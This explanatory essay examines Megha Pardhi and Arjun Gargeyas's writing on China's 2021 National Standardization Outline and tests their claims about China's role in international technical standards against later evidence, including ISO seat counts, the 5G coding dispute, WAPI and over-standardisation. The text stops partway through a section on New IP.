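# Megha Pardhi on China Standards 2035 and China's role in setting technology standards

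## Pardhi's writings and the Chinese plan they analyse

Megha Pardhi is an Indian analyst who studies China's armed forces and the emerging technologies they use. In January 2022 she and Arjun Gargeyas published a paper with the Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank in Bengaluru, on how China sets technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products work together or meet a set level of quality or safety. They also wrote an article on the subject for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. In both they examine the National Standardization Development Outline ("the Outline"), a strategy that China's leadership released in October 2021. Foreign commentators often call the same effort China Standards 2035, the name of an earlier research project.

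### Pardhi and her work on standards

According to the Takshashila Institution's profile, *Megha Pardhi*, she holds a bachelor's degree in electronics and telecommunication from Maharashtra Institute of Technology in Pune and a master's in politics and international relations from Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, and she knows Mandarin. She interned at India's foreign ministry, at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and at two Indian research institutes before becoming a research analyst at Takshashila, a post she has since left. There she studied the People's Liberation Army (PLA), particularly its use of artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, quantum computing and information warfare.

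Most of her writing is about the military, including an Asia Times article on military AI that The Next Web (2021) quoted, and only a small part is about standards. Her newsletter, *China Tech Dispatch*, follows Chinese writing on technology and war. The twelve issues from May 2022 to April 2023 have titles about electronic warfare, cognitive warfare, ChatGPT on the battlefield and, in some cases, Chinese internet regulation. None of the titles mentions technical standards. She resumed the newsletter after a gap of about three years, and the newest issues in Reletter's *China Tech Dispatch* listing discuss articles from PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper.

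The longer of Pardhi's two pieces with Gargeyas is the Takshashila issue paper *China's Technical Standardisation Framework* (2022), which runs to about twenty pages. It covers the background and drivers of China's policy, the Outline itself, and potential challenges. In a table, Gargeyas and Pardhi sort the Outline's tasks into seven areas: innovation, industry, green development, urban and rural construction, opening to the outside world, reform, and the foundations of the standards system. Their summary calls the goals "lofty" and names three things that could frustrate them: interoperability (whether products from different makers and countries work together), over-standardisation (more standards than producers can usefully handle), and geopolitical pushback. Their reference list includes the Chinese text of the Outline, an item from the PLA Daily site dated the day after the Outline's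 release, and Western and international studies such as Teleanu's *The geopolitics of digital standards* (2021).

The shorter piece, "What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document?", appeared in The Diplomat. It covers innovation, industrial upgrading, green development and the promotion of Chinese standards abroad, and focuses mainly on why Beijing wants these things. Pardhi and Gargeyas wrote both works together, and the order of their names varies, so the arguments can't be credited to either of them alone. Gargeyas also wrote two similarly titled works without Pardhi: the Takshashila Institution's *Navigating the Geopolitics of International Technical Standards for India* (2021) and a separate Diplomat article, *China's 'Standards 2035' Project Could Result in a Technological Cold War*.

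Pardhi and Gargeyas were writing for an audience that had only recently become interested in China's role in setting technical standards. In December 2021, DigiChina's *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards*, a forum at Stanford University, opened with the remark that interest and concern had risen in recent months.

### What a standard is, and who votes on it

A sheet of A4 printer paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres because an international standard fixes those dimensions, so a printer built in Japan takes paper milled in Finland. No international rule requires the mill to cut to that size, but it would struggle to sell anything else. Most standards are similarly voluntary until a law or contract requires them, though producers may find them hard to ignore long before that. In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021)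 list more important examples, from the dimensions of cargo containers to the protocols that route internet traffic. They explain that committees of experts from industry, government and universities usually write the standards.

Four international bodies recur in arguments about China, and they differ in who holds the vote.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets standards for most industries and has one member per country. China's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), while the US member is a private non-profit. Members nominate experts, who draft standards in technical committees, and then the members vote. Leaving aside abstentions, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the countries participating in the committee's work vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The International Electrotechnical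 Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic equipment, working through national committees and using the same voting thresholds.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, though companies and universities can pay to join its technical work. It makes decisions mostly by consensus, but governments make the final decision where a standard touches on policy or regulation. According to Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice*, the ITU's role in telecommunications has in practice been limited to defining requirements and approving standards that meet them, while others develop the standards.

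For mobile networks, "others" means the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which wrote the 5G specifications. Seven regional and national standards organisations run it, including one from China and one from India. The participants come mainly from companies that belong to one of the seven. They too aim for consensus. If they can't reach it, the member companies vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass.

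A government can therefore act directly in ISO, where its agency may hold the national vote, but in 3GPP it has to work largely through firms that send engineers and offer usable proposals. This is why there is unease over reports that Chinese participants were forced to vote for proposals from Huawei, the telecommunications company. Sheehan and colleagues, who relay these reports, treat the practice as a serious breach of the norm that the best technology should win, but they leave open how common it is.

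### Six kinds of Chinese standard

Chinese law recognises six kinds of standard, and their English names vary between translators. "Recommended" standards are also called "voluntary" standards, "industry" standards are also called "sector" standards, and "association" standards are also called "group" standards.

| Kind | Who is responsible | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | Ministries draft; SAC approves projects, numbers the standards and notifies the World Trade Organization | Binding |
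| Recommended national | SAC | Voluntary |
| Industry | The ministry in charge of the sector, which files the standard with SAC | Voluntary |
| Local | Provincial and some city authorities, which also file with SAC | Voluntary |
| Association | Industry groups outside the government | Voluntary |
| Enterprise | A single company, for its own products | The company declares it and must then keep to it |

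The account of SAC's duties comes from SESEC's *Recent China's Standardization Development* (2026). The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and Europe's standards organisations fund SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, to follow Chinese developments.

China's present standards system dates from a revised Standardization Law, which the legislature passed in November 2017 and which took effect on 1 January 2018. Under the old law of 1988, ministries and local governments could issue mandatory standards, so a manufacturer might face binding rules from several authorities at once. The revision reserved mandatory status, with some exceptions, for national standards that protect interests such as health, safety, security and the environment. It also gave legal status to association standards, which resemble the voluntary, industry-written standards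 common in Europe and the United States. Sheehan and colleagues recount that China had begun to let bodies outside the government write these in reforms that started in 2014. Under the revised law, companies no longer had to file their product standards with the authorities and could instead publish a declaration of the standards they followed.

In section 28 of the Outline, as translated in SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), the leadership tells officials to use standards in regulations, government procurement, market access and quality supervision. A firm may therefore lose a public contract for ignoring a recommended standard, even though compliance is voluntary. In discussing voluntary standards in section 25, the leadership also warns against local protection and trade monopoly, which suggests that the 2018 law had not ended either.

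### The research project, the Outline and the plans that followed

China Standards 2035 began in 2018 as a research project, led by SAC, on the country's long-term standards strategy. Many readers abroad mistook it for a plan. China Briefing's *What is the China Standards 2035 Plan* told businesses that China was about to release a blueprint, based on two years of research, for setting global standards in 5G, the Internet of Things and artificial intelligence. The South China Morning Post's opinion article *China Standards 2035* treated the blueprint as already published. Pardhi and Gargeyas list that article among their references but correctly call China Standards 2035 a project throughout.

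No plan under that name appeared. Sheehan and colleagues report that the project's recommendations met "fierce resistance" from other ministries and from local standardization bureaus, which feared losing their power to set standards. As the table above shows, industry standards belong to the ministries and local standards to local governments. Instead, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the Outline in October 2021, which gave it more authority than SAC could have.

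It is harder to say how closely the Outline follows the project. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes China Standards 2035 as a strategy announced in 2018 and adopted three years later through the Outline. In Pardhi and Gargeyas's summary, the Outline "consolidates the goals" of the project, and in their Diplomat article it is the first official document to detail China's ambitions in the field for the coming decade. Their wording is safer than "adopted" because it leaves open the possibility that the project's recommendations, which met fierce resistance, changed before they reached the Central Committee, as they may well have done. In any case, anyone who wants to hold China to what it promised has to work from the Outline.

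The Outline is short for a national strategy, at about 8,000 Chinese characters in 35 sections, and its subjects range from quantum information to rural toilets. Most sections are instructions to "improve" or "accelerate" something. The last two sections set out ways to make officials comply. Section 34 instructs every province to include standardization in its government's performance evaluation, and section 35 promises financial support, rewards, and a system for judging how well officials carry out the Outline.

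SAC and seven other government bodies quickly followed with a detailed plan in December 2021, covering the national standards system up to 2025, as Caixin Global's *China Green Bulletin* (2021) reported. This "14th Five-Year" plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeats several of the Outline's targets and adds others. Its targets include reviewing existing standards every five years on average, 500 new pilot schemes, and an 85 percent match between China's technical committees and those of the international standards organisations. A Chinese committee that mirrors an ISO committee can prepare positions and experts for it.

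Narrower plans came later. SAC and five ministries drew up the Urban Standardization Action Plan with the stated aim of implementing the Outline in cities (China Standardization, 2023). ORCA's *Shaping next generation technology* describes an action plan on information standards for 2024 to 2027 that covers AI and data security. In December 2024, China created a 41-member committee on AI standards that includes members from Peking University and the technology company Baidu.

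### The targets for 2025 and the aim for 2035

The Outline has two deadlines. For 2025 the leadership described several broad shifts, such as from quantity to quality and from standards that mostly come from the government to an equal role for government and market. It then attached four numbers:

- China would adopt more than 85 percent of international standards as national ones.
- Drafting a national standard would take less than 18 months on average.
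- More than half of key technology projects would include research on standards.
- China would have more than 50 "innovation bases", centres for developing technical standards.

The first target is the one foreign readers quote, and it is easy to get backwards. Sheehan and colleagues describe it as a goal of aligning 85 percent of China's *domestic* standards with international ones. In the CSET and SESEC translations, the percentage is of *international* standards. Suppose there were 100 international standards, and 85 of China's 300 national standards were one-for-one adoptions of them. China would hit the target exactly, but only 28 percent of its own standards would have an international origin. A high adoption rate is therefore compatible with many purely Chinese standards. Sheehan and colleagues would give the figure little weight anyway, since officials can easily stretch what counts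 as an international standard and what counts as alignment.

The target for technology projects is even less clear. In CSET's translation, the "proportion of standardization research content" in certain science and technology projects is to pass 50 percent, which could almost mean that half of the research should be about standards. SESEC translates the measure as the rate of standards research achievements from such projects. SESEC's reading fits the surrounding text better. Section 4 of the Outline makes standards an important output of science programmes, and the December 2021 plan includes the goal of turning a larger share of project results into national standards. On that reading, a project counts towards the target if it produces research that a standards committee can use, whether or not a finished standard follows.

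The 18-month target is an average, so some standards could take far longer without breaching it. The innovation bases are meant to bring together expertise in standards, testing, certification and intellectual property. Counting them shows whether China built them, but is little help in judging whether they produce good standards.

The 2025 deadline for all four targets has passed, and SESEC (2026) already tracks the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030.

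The leadership gave no numbers for 2035. It described a system driven by the market and guided by the government, with enterprises as the main actors. The translations differ on the government's role, which CSET renders as "government-guided" and SESEC as "government-led". Section 34 supports the stronger wording, since it places standardization under the Party's overall leadership. Sheehan and colleagues nevertheless think industry's larger role is real, because no government employs enough engineers to write every standard a modern economy needs. They expect companies to write more of the standards within a system that the state continues to direct.

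## Pardhi and Gargeyas's argument about why China wants to set standards

In their article for The Diplomat, Pardhi and Gargeyas rest their argument on four premises:

1. Standards raise the quality of research and industry inside China, including in green industries such as solar power.
2. Companies whose technology becomes part of a standard earn royalties and a first-mover advantage.
3. Technical strength and more seats on international committees give China influence over what the standards contain.
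4. Chinese standards spread abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects in other countries, and through two groups of states to which China belongs, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

Pardhi and Gargeyas conclude that China's "ultimate goal" is to influence international standard-setting so that its domestic standards attain global status. This conclusion depends mostly on their claims about royalties, committees and projects abroad. The benefits at home wouldn't be enough to support it, since a government can want better steel whether or not foreigners use its specifications.

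### Better standards for Chinese industry

Pardhi and Gargeyas see the standards policy as an extension of Made in China 2025, the plan for moving Chinese manufacturing into more advanced products. According to Sheehan and colleagues, officials set a standard high so that manufacturers have to improve their processes to meet it. One Chinese official told the scholar Tim Rühlig, "We need better quality and therefore higher technical standards." Sheehan and colleagues warn that in a fast-moving field, a standard written too early ties producers to technology that soon goes out of date.

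It is less clear that the method works. SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026) includes a fairly blunt account of its problems by Li Aixian, a former vice president of the China National Institute of Standardization. People with smart homes often need a separate app for nearly every device. In a survey of 1,533 specialised smaller companies, over half had never taken part in writing a national standard. More than five years after one key mandatory food safety standard came in, only 55.5 percent of the businesses concerned reportedly knew about it.

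By February 2026, China had published 51 national standards in key areas of its carbon policy and was developing 49 more, according to Xu (2026) in *Summary on SESEC 2026 Reception*. Rules for corporate carbon accounting already covered 22 industries. These rules set out how companies count their emissions, so any effect on production is indirect.

Pardhi and Gargeyas also claim that climate standards are a way of controlling the renewable energy markets in which China leads. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* describes a project that fits this claim well, in which China is leading IEC work on how to calculate the carbon footprint of solar modules. If buyers start choosing panels by their footprint, sales could depend heavily on details such as how the standard counts the coal-fired electricity used to make the silicon. Other countries'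 committees will also vote on the text, so China can't decide the method alone.

### Royalties and the 5G codes

A standard-essential patent is one that anyone following a standard must use, and so must normally license. A company that gets its patented technology into a global standard can therefore collect royalties from competitors, and it also has a head start in making the products. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, accept this part of the argument and add that countries gain in the same way when their firms own a large share of the patents.

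Pardhi and Gargeyas think royalties appeal to Beijing because China's exports as a share of GDP "have halved over the past decade". World Bank figures only partly support this. Exports of goods and services fell from a peak of about 36 percent of GDP in 2006 to about 20 percent in 2021, so the ratio nearly halved, but over fifteen years. In the decade before the article appeared, it fell by roughly a quarter, from about 27 percent to 20. The ratio fell because exports grew more slowly than the rest of the economy, which is a weak reason for a government to seek royalties.

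They also write of Huawei "dominating the 5G standards". But Huawei won only part of the best-known fight over 5G, which was about channel coding. Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so the sender adds extra bits to each message that let the receiver detect and correct them. A channel code is the method for generating those bits. Huawei backed polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. Qualcomm, Samsung and others backed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager had devised at MIT in the early 1960s. In late 2016, 3GPP chose LDPC for mobile broadband's data channels, which carry what users send and receive, and polar codes for its control channels, which carry short instructions such as when a phone may transmit.

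Every 5G phone thus uses the code Huawei preferred, but video calls use the one its rivals preferred. The code Huawei backed also wasn't invented in China, although the company put a lot of work into developing it and holds patents on the results.

Companies license their 5G patents as a bundle, so nobody sells a licence for polar codes alone. In 2021 Huawei said it would charge at most $2.50 per 5G phone. For a 5G phone that also works on older networks, Qualcomm's published rate is 3.25 percent of the selling price, capped at $13 for phones that sell for $400 or more. That cap is about five times Huawei's. Large manufacturers negotiate in private and often swap licences, so what they pay may be quite different from these list prices.

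Huawei has a better claim to the lead in patent counts, where it has been at or near the top for patents declared essential to 5G. But patent owners make those declarations themselves, and standards bodies don't check them. "Dominating" is too strong a word for a company that had to share the main technical decision with its competitors. SESEC reports that China's own authorities believe the country has a "capability and commitment gap" in the contest over the rules for such patents.

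### Counting China's seats

Pardhi and Gargeyas describe a global competition for leadership posts in standards bodies. In ISO and the IEC, one country's standards body serves as the secretariat of each committee, organising its work and helping to set its agenda. Experts in working groups under each committee draft the standards, led by a convenor.

China's presence has grown on every measure, but sources give different counts, even for the same year. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that China participated in 668 ISO committees in 2021, while SESEC's *Participation in ISO* gives 732.

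| Date | ISO committees with China as a participating member | ISO secretariats held by China | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 668 (third) | 69 (sixth) | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| November 2021 | 732 (first) | | SESEC |
| March 2025 | 778 (first) | 90 (third) | Clingendael |
| Early 2026 | "99%" of technical work | 104 (fourth) | SESEC |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. In March 2025 only Germany, with 134 secretariats, and the United States, with 92, were ahead of China, and Japan and France had fewer than 85 each. (Clingendael's text puts China second, but its table shows it third.) For China to be fourth with 104 a year later, two countries besides Germany would have had to rise above 104. The two counts probably use different methods. The number of Chinese experts in ISO is even less certain. SESEC gives more than 14,000, the most of any country, while Cheng (2025),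 in *China deepens standards cooperation*, reported about 5,000 only months earlier. One may count people and the other seats, since an expert can sit on several groups.

A broader measure counts convenors as well as secretariats. Using it, Barrett (2024) calculated in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* that China went from 21 leadership positions in ISO in 1998 to 373 in 2023. ISO's figures for 2023 add up to 509 for the United States, 500 for Germany and 309 for Japan. China was clearly in third place and was catching up with the top two, but members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of the positions. Barrett also compared countries' positions with their patents and scientific articles, and found that China's rise largely reflects its growing economy and research output. European countries hold more positions than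 their output would predict. Barrett saw no sign yet that China had captured either ISO or the IEC, though he thinks the risk could emerge later.

China took part in 195 of the IEC's 216 committees in 2024 but ran only 15 secretariats, the sixth most, compared with Germany's 38. It has since gained the chair of at least one subcommittee, on smart manufacturing, according to Global Times' *Chinese expert elected inaugural chair of new IEC subcommittee on advanced manufacturing* (2026).

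The ITU had a Chinese secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, from 2015 to 2022; an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him. Clingendael notes that in 2019 Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications to the ITU, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined. This figure is the least reliable sign of influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that the Chinese government subsidizes each proposal, that many of the proposals are poor, and that much of the industry ignores ITU standards.

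Official Chinese figures for output need similar care. The standards agency's review of the last five-year plan, as summarised by SESEC, gives two figures for the number of international standards China led, 1,079 and 532. A Hindi-language report by CRI (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, gives 220 in ISO and the IEC for the first nine months of 2026. "Leading" a standard could mean anything from drafting most of it to supplying the project leader.

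According to Li Aixian's presentation, the United States has held senior leadership roles in ISO eight times as often as China, Germany six times as often, and Japan five times as often. Chinese press releases tend to leave out this comparison.

### The committee on artificial intelligence

ISO and the IEC write their general AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. China is well placed in JTC 1 as a whole, with 34 leadership posts and more than 1,000 registered experts by July 2025, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025). It is one of only six countries, including India, with experts in every working group.

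Americans hold the top posts in SC 42. ISO lists the US standards body as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. In November 2024, China led one of the five main working groups, on computational approaches, and an American led the group on data (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By December 2025, a Chinese expert led the data group as well. That month China had over 100 experts in SC 42, who had led six published documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The six cover topics such as data quality, the controllability of automated systems and ways to measure how well a program classifies. Two of them are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements.

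Eleven documents is far fewer than the 78 that China's market regulator claims. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) relays the regulator's count of 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Other committees write many of the sector standards, which explains part of the gap. But 29 foundational standards is still well above what China had led in SC 42 less than a year earlier, so the regulator must be including work done elsewhere or defining leadership more loosely.

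China is leading one of the five unfinished documents, SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, while Chinese experts are also drafting a national standard on the subject. The national standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text. They plan to borrow its framework, but they told a meeting in December 2025 that its specifications were unlikely to work directly in China and that they would rewrite them heavily. The national standard will probably not count as an adoption of the international one, and many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard first. One would expect the two texts to match if China's aim were simply to make its domestic standards global.

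### Who gets the posts, and how they vote

In the article's weakest sentence, Pardhi and Gargeyas write that individuals get leadership positions "solely based on their experience and qualifications". In the next sentence, they write that the growing number of people from Chinese firms serves the government's aims.

Qualifications matter, but "solely" is wrong for ISO, where national standards bodies nominate committee chairs and a management board appoints them. The first decision in JSA's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), a Japanese translation of the board's rulings, lists each new chair next to the body that nominated them. China's nominating body is SAC, a government agency. The state also chooses which institutions can compete. In August 2026 China's market regulator invited organisations to apply to run secretariats for new ISO and IEC bodies on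 smart cities, as SESEC reported, and earlier in the year it gave preliminary approval to institutions seeking roles in the IEC.

How participants vote also bears on whether standards are chosen on merit. The reports of pressure to vote for Huawei go back to the Wall Street Journal, which in 2021 described two meetings on telecommunications standards where Chinese participants were told how to vote. To find out how common this was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read the submissions that fifteen American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had made to a US government inquiry. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals told them privately that such incidents were exceptions.

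Fifteen submissions is a small sample, and some of the organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington, as Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge. European practitioners have told Clingendael that countries do align their votes, although the rules forbid it. But a bloc vote has limited effect where decisions need broad consent, and companies can ignore a bad standard once it passes. Pardhi and Gargeyas are right that seats help China, but they say little about how much. On the evidence, a seat helps more in a working group that drafts a text people need than in an ITU committee full of subsidised proposals.

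### Standards along the Belt and Road

By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, according to Clingendael. The official review that SESEC summarised in late 2025 lists 65 cooperation documents with 48 Belt and Road countries, a narrower group. It also mentions standing arrangements for cooperation in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation but names no standard that has come out of either. Cheng reported that China has published 2,484 foreign-language editions of its national standards, which make the standards easier to use but don't show that anyone uses them.

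Sheehan and Feldgoise consider most of the Belt and Road agreements ceremonial. Chinese standards experts themselves say that the memorandums have "no substance".

Railways are the clear exception. The official review names eight international railway projects that use Chinese standards, including the line from China to Laos and the Jakarta–Bandung high-speed railway in Indonesia, where the standards cover the track gauge, tunnels, signals and carriages. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that Chinese railway companies often require Chinese standards as a condition of their financing packages. If only Chinese suppliers build equipment to those standards, the host country has to buy parts and maintenance from them for decades, even if no committee has voted for the standards.

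The examples outside railways are small. In Zambia, Chinese and local experts wrote more than 30 agricultural standards together, and farmers there reportedly extract 15 percent more oil from marigolds. China has also arranged for 44 countries to recognize its standard for iron pipe fittings, which helps its exporters. Clingendael suspects that China also hopes countries that adopt its norms will later support them in ISO or the ITU. That is plausible, but so far it is an inference, and showing it would take voting records. Pardhi and Gargeyas's claim that China exports standards through its projects in Asia and Africa is well supported, but using a standard on a railway in Java is still far from making it global.

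### Ambition, propaganda and industrial policy

Before the Outline came out, Naomi Wilson, who worked for a technology trade association, warned American officials in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* against taking Chinese plans at face value. She called such plans "part inspirational, part aspirational, and part chest-puffing propaganda", written mostly to motivate a Chinese audience. She pointed out that Beijing rewards the number of contributions to standards bodies regardless of quality, and that companies are free to choose the standards that suit their products.

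Her warning about numbers has held up well, as the ITU figures show. She was less right about the plan itself. The Outline does more than encourage standards work, because it makes standards part of how provincial governments are judged. Companies are also less free to choose than she suggested when a railway contract or public tender specifies the standard. Her employer's members had an interest in keeping standards bodies open and politicians out of them, though that doesn't make her wrong.

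Sheehan and colleagues take the Outline more seriously, but read it largely as a plan to upgrade industry at home and give companies more of the work of setting standards. Later events support the emphasis on domestic industry. Premier Li Qiang's State Council study session on standards in October 2025 focused on economic development through better standards, and the reforms that Li Aixian went on to recommend were mostly domestic. Companies have been slower to gain a larger role. After four years, SESEC still found limited progress on enterprise-led standards and noted that government dominates even some association standards.

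Pardhi and Gargeyas give half of their article to the domestic motives, but they overreach in calling global status the "ultimate goal". Beijing plainly wants its standards used abroad, and the Outline says so. But of the seven areas into which they sorted the Outline's tasks in their issue paper, only one, opening to the outside world, is mainly about other countries. China had also adopted more than 94 percent of international standards as its own by early 2026.

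## Three obstacles they foresaw, tested against later evidence

In their issue paper, Pardhi and Gargeyas warned that interoperability, over-standardisation and geopolitical pushback might frustrate China's plans. Nearly five years later, over-standardisation looks like the best of these predictions. China had already learned about interoperability from setbacks in the 2000s. Foreign governments have pushed back hard in a few places, but with little visible effect on China's work in most committees.

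### Interoperability and the failure of WAPI

When a country writes its own standard for a product, its manufacturers have to design and test one version for home and another for export. A firm that makes only the home version may be unable to sell abroad because its products won't connect to foreign equipment. Foreign firms face the same problem selling into that country, so a separate standard can protect the home market, but the extra expense and lost sales are large for a big exporter like China.

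In 2003, as Tech Monitor recounts, the Chinese government announced that all wireless local networks sold in China would have to use WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a Chinese method for encrypting a wireless network and checking which devices may join. WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i, the Wi-Fi security standard from the IEEE, a US-based engineers' association. The radio technology was otherwise much the same, so a laptop using one standard and a router using the other could pick up each other's signals but fail to connect.

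After a standoff with Washington, China backed down on the mandate and took WAPI to ISO. In separate votes in early 2006, only 22 percent of the members supported WAPI, while 86 percent supported 802.11i, according to voting documents described by InformationWeek. A major concern was that WAPI's security protocols weren't open enough. WAPI's promoters accused the American side of "dirty tricks", and China said it would keep using WAPI at home, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). The Chinese delegation then walked out of the appeal meeting in the Czech Republic, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006). Three years later, ISO's Chinese member, the China National Body, was still arguing for WAPI and refusing to make 802.11i a Chinese national standard.

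The stalemate hurt phone makers and their customers. The first iPhones officially sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi. A 2010 version supported both WAPI and ordinary Wi-Fi.

Voo and Creemers (2021), in *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, note that neither WAPI nor TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for 3G phones, was widely adopted abroad. They think mandating home-grown standards may have raised Chinese companies' costs and cut their access to foreign markets. They say the market regulator recognised this, drafted rules that Chinese standards should be based on international ones, and encouraged experts to develop Chinese and international standards in parallel.

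The adoption rate suggests that this approach is now widespread. Gong and Zhang, in *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, put the rate at 38 percent in 2001. By the end of 2025 it was 88.9 percent, according to China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). A Chinese factory that follows an adopted standard can usually sell the same product at home and abroad, so the obstacle has shrunk for most industrial goods.

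However, the rate can hide the cases that cause trouble. Gong and Zhang explain that officials count only the international standards they judge suitable for China, so refusing the others doesn't lower the rate. China's rules also allow it to adopt a standard in modified form, and a small change to a security protocol can stop two devices from connecting. The choice of which standards to count may also explain why another figure, for early 2026, is above 94 percent, since the rate can hardly have risen five points in a few weeks.

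### The idea of a Chinese technology bloc

In a 2021 article for The Diplomat, written without Pardhi, Gargeyas suggested that China wanted to create "its own technological bloc". It would export standards through agreements with other countries, especially developing ones where it had invested, and offer them specifications that were cheaper and easier to adopt. Regional variants would then replace accepted standards and split the technology sector. But a real bloc would put Chinese exports at risk, because, as Gargeyas observes in the same article, a common standard helps China export more by letting its products work with Western ones.

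China has signed more agreements, though most such agreements are ceremonial. Gong and Zhang count 108 at the end of 2023, with 65 national, regional and international bodies. An official told a State Council press conference in February 2026 that two years later the total was 130, with 75 countries and organisations. SESEC (2025) reported that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation launched a mechanism for cooperation on standards in July 2025.

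Stronger evidence is that China's leaders left a proposed regional standards forum out of the Outline. Rühlig (2023), in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, describes the proposal, which came from the China Standards 2035 project. The forum would have been open to experts from Belt and Road countries. Its members would have coordinated before ISO and IEC meetings and written regional standards of their own, which would have been the start of a bloc. Rühlig cautions that the idea could return. For now, Gargeyas's thesis fits Chinese-built railways much better than phones or solar panels, which China wants to sell everywhere.

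### Over-standardisation

When standards multiply, producers have to find out which ones apply, obtain the texts and test their goods against each. If two standards overlap, different customers may ask for different ones. Experts also have less time for the standards that matter.

China started its reforms by cutting mandatory standards. According to Gong and Zhang, it had 2,111 mandatory national standards in 2019, down about 41 percent from an implied total of nearly 3,600. The market regulator merged 22 standards on lamp safety into one. Rühlig puts the cut at around 75 percent, perhaps because he includes industry and local standards that used to be mandatory.

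Voluntary standards went the other way. China had roughly 37,000 national standards at the end of 2018, the law's first year in force, and more than 44,000 five years later. Association standards grew so much faster that the national share of the total still fell. Gong and Zhang give these shares, which leave out the standards that companies write for themselves:

| Kind of standard | 2018 | 2023 |
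|---|---|---|
| National | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| Industry | 42.8% | 30.0% |
| Local | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| Association | 6.1% | 27.6% |

In 2018 there was about one association standard for every four national ones. By 2023 there were five for every three.

By 2025 more than 8,000 associations had published over 100,000 standards. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Development Characteristics and Trends of Chinese Association Standards*, used software to analyse the wording of the standards on the national platform. They found that 21 of 763 service standards from the ten most active associations had been split into 118 separately published parts. Publication peaks every December, possibly because associations face year-end performance reviews. Associations registered with local authorities publish more than those registered nationally, although they more often lack specialist staff.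 Many association standards cover safety, where Wang and colleagues think the government should normally set the minimum.

Subsidies probably make this worse. Rühlig reports that many Chinese cities pay firms to develop standards. In 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan (over $4,000) for a contribution to an international standard, and payments elsewhere reach a million yuan. He warns that paying per contribution encourages firms to split one contribution into several, though the authorities cap the subsidies.

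Having many standards isn't harmful in itself. The United States has almost 300 accredited standards organisations, some of which write competing standards, and it lets the market choose among them. Gong and Zhang argue similarly that, for China's voluntary standards, competition rewards technical merit and makes an industry less likely to get stuck with a bad one. That works if buyers can tell a good standard from a poor one and are free to ignore the poor one. With 100,000 association standards of very uneven quality, it is hard to believe that most buyers can tell which are good.

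*Standardization in China*, from Germany's standards body DIN, lists fewer and better standards among the Outline's objectives. Yet China issued 4,929 national standards in 2025, 56 percent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026). Some replaced older standards, so the total grew by less than the number issued, but issuing so many seems at odds with moving from quantity to quality.

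China is now partly reversing even its cut in mandatory standards. Liu Hongsheng, who heads the market regulator's department for technical standards, told the State Council press conference that it had sped up the release of 113 mandatory national standards. Officials plan to make more voluntary safety standards binding in 2026. This may be justified, since regulators recently recalled about 1.4 million power banks, but manufacturers will have more binding rules to follow.

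Regulators are still trying to prune standards, though much less drastically than the regulator did with the lamps. SESEC reported that SAC planned to review mandatory standards in 2025. In 2026 officials were revising the code of good practice for association standards, and ANSI, the US standards body, commented on it (ANSI, 2026). Another ANSI newsletter reported that the market regulator had stopped accrediting "standard-based innovative enterprises", which presumably removes one incentive for companies to write standards for show.

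### New IP and the limits of forum shopping

Geopolitical pushback means that governments resist a proposal because of its country of origin, or resist the people making it because of theirs. The best-known example is New IP, although politics was only part of the reason it failed.

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules that computers use to address packets of data and routers use to pass them on. Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed a replacement, New IP, at the ITU in 2019. They argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee the speed and reliability that future uses such as remote surgery would need. A Financial Times report on the plan in 2020 caused alarm in Europe. Rühlig (2023), in *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape*, explains that critics feared a more hierarchical internet that governments could more easily monitor and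 censor.

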